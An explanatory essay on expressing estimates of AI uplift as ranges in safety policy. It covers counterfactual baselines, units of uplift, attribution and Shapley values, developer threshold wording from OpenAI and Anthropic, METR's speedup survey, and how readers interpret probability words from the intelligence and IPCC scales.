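# Stating Estimates of AI Uplift as Ranges in Safety Policy

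## What an uplift estimate says, and why it cannot be checked directly

AI uplift is how much access to an AI system changes an outcome, compared with what the same people or process would have achieved without it. People mostly use the term when the outcome is dangerous, such as an amateur producing a biological weapon, or when speed itself is the worry, as when AI systems help build more capable AI systems. Under some leading AI companies' safety policies, a judgement about uplift helps decide what protections a model needs, even though nobody can measure uplift directly.

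The claim "access to this model raises a novice's chance of success by 30%" is ambiguous. If a novice has a 10% chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure without the model, the claim could mean that the model raises this chance to 40%, an increase of 30 percentage points, or only to 13%, a relative increase of 30%. Either way, it compares how often the same novices, with the same equipment and time, would succeed with and without the model. This can't be checked directly because no novice can make the same attempt both ways, and someone who succeeded with the model might have succeeded anyway.

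A controlled trial partly solves this problem. Researchers randomly give the model to some novices and not to others, then use the second group's results to estimate how the first group would have done without the model. This gives an average uplift for the participants, task and model in that trial. But policy is usually concerned with people who intend harm and work in secret, and who would not take part in a study.

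Waiting for evidence does not help much either, because the outcomes that matter most are rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* works through a case in which AI systems add 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also produce significant results in a study of the operational side of an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then go from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the analysis equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 99% at the lower rate and 94% at the higher, so they would hardly help distinguish the two. It would take roughly 600 years without one to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, and AI capabilities would have to stay the same throughout. An epidemic would be stronger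 evidence, since it is six times as likely in any one year at the higher rate, but it would come too late to be useful and would not show whether the attacker had needed the AI.

### The basic terms

The examples here continue the case of the novices.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have happened had one thing, such as AI access or a safeguard, been different | How the novices who had the model would have done without it |
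| Baseline | The situation without the AI or safeguard, against which one measures uplift | Novices with textbooks and a search engine: 10% succeed |
| Uplift | The difference AI access makes to an outcome, compared with the same people or process without it | 40% minus 10%, or 30 percentage points |
| Point estimate | A single figure offered as the best guess | "30 percentage points" |
| Range | A lower and an upper value with a stated probability that the truth lies between them | "90% likely to be between 5 and 50 percentage points" |
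| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and results | Of 100 ranges that an expert gives at 90%, about 90 contain the truth |

Someone who gives a 90% range expects the true value to fall outside it one time in ten, and someone whose 90% ranges never miss is making them too wide. Calibration can therefore be judged only from a person's or method's record over many estimates, not from a single range. For most uplift estimates, the true value is never learned, so the range cannot be checked against it. An outsider can still examine how the same person or method has done on questions that were resolved, and how the estimate was produced.

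### Sampling error, transfer and the calculation

An uplift figure can be uncertain for several reasons, which have different remedies. Suppose the 10 percentage points in the bioterrorism example came from a hypothetical trial with 100 students in each group, in which 20 succeeded with AI and 10 without. With different students, the gap might have been 4 points or 17. This variation is sampling error, which comes from chance in who took part and how their attempts went. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 20 points. With 10,000 students in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 9 to 11 points.

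Even a narrow interval of that kind describes only the students in a trial. Testing more students does not reduce transfer uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a result from one setting holds in the setting the policy concerns. The attacker may be less able than the students or far more persistent, may lack their equipment, and may use a newer model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, reports that results in biology depend on tacit knowledge (hands-on skill that written instructions do not convey), on materials, and on conditions that vary from place to place. Several participants doubted that anyone could yet produce clean uplift estimates that generalise. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had tested models built in 2022.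 Using old models probably biases such results towards too little uplift, while a well-equipped laboratory with friendly supervision may bias them towards too much. The participants' warning against "overconfidence in either direction" seems to me to describe the evidence correctly, but it does not specify how wide the range should be.

Policy also needs the trial result converted into an estimate of annual risk. Going from a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of capable students to a sixfold rise in annual risk requires a risk model, which is a set of assumptions about how many people want to attack, how many of those would try, and how often an attempt ends in an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases these assumptions on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. An analyst who thinks that lack of motive, more than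 lack of skill, keeps attacks rare could start from the same 10 points and estimate a much smaller rise. Subject-matter experts and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar median ranges, which is some reassurance, but people who understand a problem in the same way can make the same mistake, and every forecast was highly uncertain.

The interval in a trial's results table normally covers only sampling error. Anyone who copies it into a policy document as the range for real-world uplift assumes, usually without saying so, that there is no uncertainty about transfer or the calculation.

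### Where safety policy needs such figures

Uplift is best known as a measure of harmful capability, meaning how much AI adds to what an attacker can do. Estimating it requires knowing what the same attacker could do without AI. That can't be observed directly, but trials with volunteers can at least approximate it.

The effect of AI on the speed of AI research is harder to measure in one respect, because a company has a single research programme. If its staff all use AI, there is no matching company that spent the same year without it. Past years can serve as a baseline, but the company probably had fewer researchers and less computing power then, so part of any speedup would have happened without AI.

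Policymakers also need to know how much uplift a safeguard or a law removes. Suppose the novices' chance of success is 10% without AI, 40% with an unprotected model, and 25% with a model whose filters block some requests. The filters then remove 15 of the 30 percentage points of uplift, or half. If the developer released only the filtered model, only the 25% figure describes the actual world, and the other two are counterfactual. An attacker blocked by the filters may also switch to another company's model, and the filters then prevent less harm than the count of blocked requests suggests. A law raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it applies to everyone in its jurisdiction at once and leaves few people outside it for comparison.

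### How developers word their thresholds

These judgements have consequences because developers have tied commitments to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its original safety policy on if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards should follow if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Its current policy still matches capability thresholds to protections, although Anthropic now says it cannot promise on its own to meet everything it recommends for the industry.

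OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the counterfactual explicit. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model at this level must have robust safeguards before release. The same wording defines Tier 2 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet its obligations under Californian and European Union rules. The wording may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

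OpenAI has specified the novice and the baseline, but not the amount of uplift. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, it would triple the chance and add two percentage points, and two careful readers could disagree about whether that is meaningful. Elsewhere in its governance framework, OpenAI writes of "minimal advantage", "minor uplift" and, for cyberattacks, "substantial capability uplift", again without figures. The framework does give figures for the size of the harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but not for how much likelier a model may make such an incident.

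Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons differently. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, the threshold for non-novel weapons covers AI systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold includes no uplift figure or stated baseline.

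Anthropic's test for novel weapons is whether an AI system can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes give hundreds as an example of that small number, and a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". This is much more definite than "significantly help", but it still gives no probability of success with or without the model. The best models of 2023 could already do things that no tool of 2021 could, so the same new model will tend to show more uplift against OpenAI's 2021 baseline than against Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

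Safety policies do give figures when the outcome is the speed of AI research. OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is either a superhuman research agent or a model that brings about a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

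An earlier description of this number referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress itself. The two differ because doubling research effort need not double progress. The baseline is still a matter of judgement, because Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". That expected pace becomes more of an extrapolation with each year in which AI does more of the research.

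Both companies acknowledge that applying the thresholds takes considerable judgement. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, the company concluded that it had met the current threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based that conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

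## Defining the quantity before putting a number on it

Two people who disagree about how much uplift a model gives may be estimating different things. An estimate depends on who gets the help, which tools they would otherwise use, what they are trying to do, how long they have, and the unit used to report the gain.

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its new model would help novices grow a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one. Within six months, 2% of novices succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 6% succeed when they also have the model. These and all later figures about this virus are imaginary.

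### People, tools, task and time

The 2% and 6% are averages, and they may describe hardly anyone. Perhaps one novice in ten has worked in a laboratory. If the model raises success from 11% to 42% in that group, and from 1% to 2% among everyone else, the overall averages are still 2% and 6%. An analyst worried about attackers with a little training should report an uplift of 31 percentage points, and one worried about complete beginners should report 1 point.

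Researchers and developers define "novice" differently. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), 527 non-experts planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Volunteers for the biological part had to have passed at least one college course in a relevant life science, but could not have finished a biology degree. A biology graduate was therefore too qualified for that part, but would fit Anthropic's description of someone with a basic technical background. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that researchers do not yet fully understand which user characteristics affect uplift. For example, a company's own employees, if used as test participants, may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

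The next choice is the baseline. If novices could already use last year's model, and 5% of them succeeded with it, then the new model adds 4 points over a search engine, which is the effect of AI as a whole, but only 1 point over last year's model, which is the effect of this release. Organisations also use the word "uplift" for different comparisons. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute applies it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

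The task matters at least as much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But in the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the time saved on a pipetting exercise was small enough to be due to chance. A model may answer questions about growing a virus very well and still do little for someone with poor manual skills.

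Even a single task can involve two separate questions about uplift. In the Amazon study, some of the volunteers wrote a plan with a search engine and later revised it with the model, while others had the model from the start. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. For at least one type of attack, the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on writing a plan from scratch and on revising one. A study that measured only one of these effects would have been misleading about the other. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the feasibility scores were the experts' judgements.

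*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) mentions success or failure after a given time as one simple outcome, but the choice of deadline can change the result a great deal. If 2% of novices without the model and 6% of those with it succeed within six months, and the rest keep trying with the same chances in every six-month period, about 18% and 46% will have succeeded after five years. The gap grows from 4 points to 28, while the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.5. A six-month trial could not show whether the model instead only saves time, in which case the novices without it would catch up and the five-year figures might be 9% and 10%.

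Success per attempt is also only one part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk from each type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. AI can increase any of them. If 50 people a year would try to grow the virus without the model and 2% would succeed, there would be one success a year. If the model raises the success rate to 6% and also leads another 50 people to try, there would be six, a sixfold increase even though the chance per attempt only tripled. Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattack scenarios and found that no single factor accounted for most of the uplift in every one, though they advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

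*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template, and a writer who fills it in has to settle most of these choices. For the virus, the sentence might read, "Among adults who have passed one college biology course, six months' access to the model raised the share who grew the virus from 2% to 6%, compared with textbooks and a search engine." The template also includes a confidence interval and a statement of where the claim would need more evidence. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes beyond what the study can support.

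### One result in several units

Even with the two percentages clearly defined, there are several correct ways to report the difference between them. The table also includes a safeguard, a filter that lowers the success rate of novices with the model from 6% to 3%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in percentage points | 6% − 2% | 4 points |
| Relative increase | (6 − 2) ÷ 2 | 200% |
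| Fold uplift | 6 ÷ 2 | Threefold |
| Share of successes attributable to AI | (6 − 2) ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Share of uplift removed by the filter | (6 − 3) ÷ (6 − 2) | 75% |
| Share of all successes prevented by the filter | (6 − 3) ÷ 6 | 50% |

Of every six novices who succeed with the unfiltered model, two would have succeeded with a search engine, so a filter on the model isn't expected to stop them. The uplift is the other four successes. If the filter prevents three of those, a developer could correctly say that it removes 75% of the uplift, while a critic could say, also correctly, that it prevents only half of the successes.

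Some of these figures convert into one another without further information. A threefold uplift is always a 200% increase, and always makes 67% of successes attributable to AI. But converting "threefold" into percentage points requires the baseline. Going from 2% to 6% and going from 0.02% to 0.06% are both threefold uplifts, but among 10,000 novices the first means 400 extra successes and the second means four.

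Whether an uplift counts as large can depend on the unit. Gupta and colleagues call an uplift material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the measurement scale, which for a probability means 10 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio, and suggest fivefold as an example of the smallest effect that a study should be designed to detect. A rise from 2% to 11% meets only the fivefold threshold, while a rise from 40% to 52% meets only the 10-point threshold. The second rise produces more extra successes per hundred attempts, 12 compared with 9. Percentage points are usually the better unit for estimating harm, because multiplying them by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. A ratio is more convenient for scaling up an existing estimate of annual risk without AI.

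Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it has no unit, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. But it can mislead when the baseline success rate is high or zero. If half of the novices succeed without AI, no model can do more than double their success rate. If none succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the true baseline is zero. But if none of 50 novices succeeds without the model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the ratio might be infinite only because the trial was small.

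### When both figures are ranges

Nobody would know either success rate exactly, and even fairly modest ranges for the two rates can produce a wide range for uplift. Suppose an expert puts the baseline between 1% and 4%, and the success rate with the model between 4% and 9%. Subtracting the highest baseline from the lowest rate with the model gives an uplift of 0 percentage points, and subtracting the lowest baseline from the highest rate with the model gives 8. The same pairings give a ratio between 1 and 9, and a share of successes attributable to AI between 0% and 89%.

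How seriously to take those outer limits depends on whether the two errors are related. If each range has a 90% probability of containing the truth, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a 90% range for the difference is about 1 to 7 points. But the expert may mostly be unsure how hard the virus is to grow, which would move both success rates in the same direction. The low ends of the two ranges then belong together (1% and 4%), as do the high ends (4% and 9%), and the uplift is between 3 and 5 points. An expert who gives separate ranges for the two success rates has therefore not yet given a range for uplift. It is better to ask for the difference directly, or at least to ask what would make both rates high or low together.

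The baseline causes even more trouble when someone estimates the share of uplift removed. If a filter lowers novices' success rate from 6% to 3%, it removes 60% of the uplift when the baseline is 1% and all of it when the baseline is 3%. With a baseline of 4%, the formula gives 150%. A figure above 100% would mean that novices do worse with the filtered model than with no model at all. This could happen if the model wasted their time, but an error in the baseline seems more likely. The share of all successes prevented is 50% whatever the baseline, because it depends only on the success rates with the filtered and unfiltered models. A developer that is unsure of the baseline should report this figure too.

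### Dividing the credit when several things are necessary

Saying that "67% of successes are attributable to AI" suggests that AI played no part in the other 33%, when it may have. Epidemiologists have the same problem with the share of disease cases they attribute to an exposure, which they call an attributable fraction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* refers to Greenland and Robins's distinction between excess cases and etiologic cases. Excess cases are those above the number that would have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases are those the exposure helped to cause. If six novices in a group succeed with the model and two would have succeeded without it, there are four excess successes. All six may have followed the model's instructions, including any who would otherwise have found a textbook. The four is also a net figure, since the model could have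 helped five people and misled one who would have succeeded alone.

Attributable fractions also depend on the deadline. The formula in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* uses the probability of disease before a given age, so the fraction can in principle change with age. In the virus example, 67% of successes are attributable to the model after six months. If the chance of success within five years is 9% without the model and 10% with it, only 10% of successes are attributable to the model by then.

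Now suppose that the extra 4 points require both the model and a mail-order kit that replaces some of the difficult bench work. With only one of them, novices still succeed 2% of the time, so taking away either one would prevent 67% of successes. Both shares are correct, but they add up to 133% because they count the same four successes.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that epidemiologists get the same result with diseases that have several causes. One of their remedies is the causal pie model, which gives weights to whole combinations of causes so that the total is 100%. Here it would give 67% to the combination of AI model and kit and 33% to everything else, without dividing the 67% between the AI model and the kit.

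Shares can also fail to add up because each calculation uses a different baseline. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* has an example with two exposures that never affect the same person. Their separate fractions are 17% and 37.5%, which add up to about 54%, but the fraction calculated for both together is about 44%. The totals differ because each separate calculation treats everyone without that exposure as if they had no exposure at all.

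Anyone who needs a separate share for the model can use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages how much each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be added. Here, whichever of the model and the kit comes first adds nothing, and the second adds 4 points. Each gets 2 points, or a third of all successes, and the baseline gets the remaining third. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) lists the properties that make this the only possible division: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the order in which factors are added makes no difference, and a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.

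These properties are reasonable, but the answer also depends on how one counts the factors. If the kit consists of three necessary parts from three suppliers, there are four factors and the model's share falls from 2 points to 1, although neither the model nor the novices have changed. In a similar example from Sempere, a charity reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one organisation, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

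Sempere goes further and argues that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. He imagines two donors who give $1,000 each to a project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of benefit. Each can claim all 15, so each may prefer this project to a separate one worth 10, even though the two separate projects would together produce 20. This is a good reason not to add up counterfactual claims, but a weaker reason to use Shapley values for a safety decision, because they are a convention for sharing credit afterwards and a regulator needs to know what will happen if it acts. Withdrawing the model while leaving the kit on sale would prevent 4 points of success, not the model's Shapley value of 2. Restricting both would still prevent 4 points, not 8.

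### What others would have done anyway

The opposite problem arises when several contributors could replace one another. Sempere's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019. He supposes that ten people copy and release it, and that all the damage is done once the first copy is public. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the other nine would have gone ahead anyway, even though the total damage is large. A Shapley calculation assigns each person a tenth of the total.

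Developers are in a similar position when their models have similar abilities. Suppose a rival's unfiltered model would give novices a 5% chance of growing the virus. Withdrawing the first developer's model would then lower their chance from 6% to 5%, not to 2%. The rival's model also makes the first developer's filter less effective. If every novice who meets the filter switches to the rival's model, their chance falls only to 5%, so the filter removes 25% of the uplift, although a test of the filter alone would have shown 75%. If half of them switch and the rest keep using the filtered model, which gives them a 3% chance, the average chance is 4% and the filter removes 50%.

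A developer that estimates the effect of its own decision should therefore include the rival in the baseline. But if every developer does only this, each can conclude that its model adds very little, even as AI in general makes the virus much easier to grow. A baseline from before any of these models existed, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, avoids this conclusion, though it overstates what one company could achieve by holding back. It makes sense to report both figures and say which decision each one is for.

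For a law, the baseline also has to include what companies would have done without it. If the developer would have installed its filter anyway, a law that requires the filter removes no uplift. If competition would have led the developer to drop the filter next year, the law removes 3 points from then on, provided novices can't switch to a model outside its jurisdiction. A test of the filter can establish the 3 points but not how the developer would have behaved, so an estimate for the law might reasonably run from 0 to 3 points even if everyone agreed on how well the filter worked.

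What others do with the effort they save also counts. In another of Sempere's cases, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. The British government's aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on the nets, and it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual impact is $750,000, which is its own $1 million minus the $500,000 it replaced, plus $250,000 of benefit elsewhere. A law that takes over work a company was already doing may likewise free the company's safety staff for something else, but only if the company keeps them.

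### Speed and value

When the outcome is research speed, "how much faster?" is ambiguous because people who use AI also change what they work on. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code but doesn't change the time for documents. If the engineer still divides the day equally between the two, they produce four documents and eight pieces of code.

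The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is between the two, depending on how useful the extra code is. It is 41% if one measures value as the square root of the product of documents and code, a formula that METR uses as an illustration. With a larger speedup, the measures differ much more. In METR's second example, AI makes code five times as fast to write, and the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

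This order (old tasks lowest, new tasks highest, value in between) holds for people who divide their time well and know how much AI speeds up each task. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind it. METR acknowledges that in practice people misjudge both, which could reverse the order. The largest gaps should come from what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even though it doesn't improve the project much.

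METR then tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers, which it ran between February and April 2026 and published in May. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on whether METR asked how many months the same value would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire, or what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without it. Using the speed figure as a measure of value would overstate the gain by half or more, even if the answers were accurate.

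There are good reasons to doubt that they were. METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR paid about 70% of the participants. It checked each response for contradictions, such as reporting longer experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, and removed 10 of the original 359. Answers to the value questions agreed moderately well with one another. But answers to the question about months differed noticeably from answers to the question about the fraction of value, though METR had intended the two to be roughly equivalent. METR also points out that consistent answers can still be wrong.

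METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they know about its earlier trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two of them had work that METR could see publicly, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even this was better described as an increase in output than in value.

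Objective records do not avoid the difficulty. Kwa (2026) has tried to infer researchers' uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, but this requires assumptions about what the extra code is worth. Even a good estimate of value would not show how fast AI is improving, which is what Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress concerns. METR's survey covers the work of individuals, so it leaves out changes in how companies organise research and anything that AI systems contribute on their own.

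## Turning words such as "some uplift" into numbers

An analyst who needs a figure for a phrase such as OpenAI's "minor uplift" has to choose one, and later readers can easily mistake that choice for a finding.

Suppose three reports on the same model each compare novices who have it with novices who have only a search engine. One reports "mild" uplift, another "some" and the third "substantial". To combine these findings, the analyst converts each word into percentage points, either as a single figure or as the range the word could fairly mean.

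| Wording | Single figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "Mild uplift" | 10 points | 2 to 20 points |
| "Some uplift" | 25 points | 5 to 40 points |
| "Substantial uplift" | 60 points | 30 to 80 points |
| Average | 31.7 points | 12 to 47 points |

The average of 31.7 points comes from the analyst's reading of three adjectives, not from a measurement. The analyst gave them values that add up to 95, and dividing by 3 produced the decimal. A colleague who read the same adjectives as 5, 15 and 40 points would get an average of 20, and another who read them as 15, 30 and 75 would get 40. Rounding 31.7 to 30 doesn't fix the error, which the analyst introduced earlier by replacing each word with one number.

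The analyst had also assumed that the words described percentage points. If the words in the first report meant a relative increase of 10%, the uplift could be as little as 1 percentage point, which is outside even the analyst's range for "mild".

The average of the ranges runs from 12 points, if all three authors meant the smallest uplift their words could fairly describe, to 47, if all three meant the largest. Treating the three as independent 90% ranges would narrow this to about 19 to 40 points, but they are probably not independent, because one analyst interpreted all three words and someone who reads "mild" too generously will probably do the same with "some". Neither range accounts for errors in the reports themselves.

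### Scales that give words fixed meanings

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates what chance they had in mind, they gave figures from 20% to 80%. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes this account from Andrew and Michael Mauboussin.

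In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argued that analysts should consistently use a few expressions of odds. He begins with an officer's three statements about a reconnaissance mission: there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and it is "possible" that the country will improve it and use it as a strategic base. The first statement is a fact. The second gives at least a rough idea of the odds, but the third would be true at almost any odds. Kent gave each of his preferred phrases a percentage and a margin, such as 75%, give or take about 12 points, for "probable". The editors of a later CIA reprint noted that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

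Official scales came later. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, requires US intelligence analysts to choose from seven bands when they express a likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, provided a similar scale for its 2007 report.

| Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
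|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: over 99% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: over 66% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
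| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on ODNI's scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An analyst who converts "likely" into a number therefore needs to know which scale, if any, the writer was using.

None of these scales defines "some uplift", because they define words for the chance that something is true, and "some" describes the size of an effect. The closest precedent is a survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also published in 1964. Wark considered words of quantity, such as "few" and "several", as well as words of probability, and thought they might have definable ranges. The survey found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

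### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true. Confidence is how good the grounds are for estimating that chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and have high confidence in that figure.

Analysts have often blurred likelihood and confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. Partly in response, Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty or confidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

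That rule has not removed the confusion. The 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a guide to likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them, as Friedman and colleagues note. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had intended to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or just that the evidence was weaker.

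The IPCC has a separate confidence scale, which *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the panel's methods, describes as an assessment of the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts. But *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The same percentage range on the likelihood scale can also mean different things. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with both frequentist statistics, which treat probability as a long-run frequency, and Bayesian statistics, which treat it as a degree of belief. He concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis under some scoring method.

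A sentence about uplift can combine words for confidence, likelihood and size. In "we have low confidence that the model is likely to give novices substantial uplift", "low confidence" describes the evidence, "likely" the chance that the claim is true, and "substantial" the amount of uplift. An analyst who sees "low" and writes down a small uplift has treated weak evidence as evidence of a small effect. If "substantial" could fairly mean 30 to 80 points, low confidence is a reason to consider values both below and above that range, not to replace it with 10.

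### How differently readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers of the IPCC's 2007 report understood its likelihood terms as the panel intended. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences from the report, such as a statement that heat waves will "very likely" continue to become more frequent. For each sentence, participants used a slider to give the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values consistent with it.

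One group saw only the sentences, while another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The definitions hardly helped, as only 6% of the ranges in the first group and 14% in the second lay entirely within the official definition, excluding "more likely than not", which was not in the table. A quarter of participants interpreted "very likely", officially above 90%, as below 70%.

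The other two groups saw a numerical range printed beside each term in the sentence itself, either the official range or a narrower one. With printed ranges, 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official definitions, compared with 53% without them. The median interpretation of "very unlikely", officially below 10%, was 17% with printed ranges and 33% without. Participants who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own.

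The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the misinterpretation. The researchers had altered four sentences to balance positive and negative terms, which left some with two negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term. Budescu, Por and colleagues later ran a similar study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

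Most of these readers were not specialists, but Kent's colleagues were, and they disagreed just as widely about "serious possibility". Writers may not notice the problem, because people tend to assume that others understand such words as they do. Lay readers also took strong words to mean probabilities closer to the middle of the scale than intended. Many readers of a safety report could therefore think a catastrophe described as "very unlikely" is much more probable than the author meant, and put too little trust in a safeguard described as "very likely" to work.

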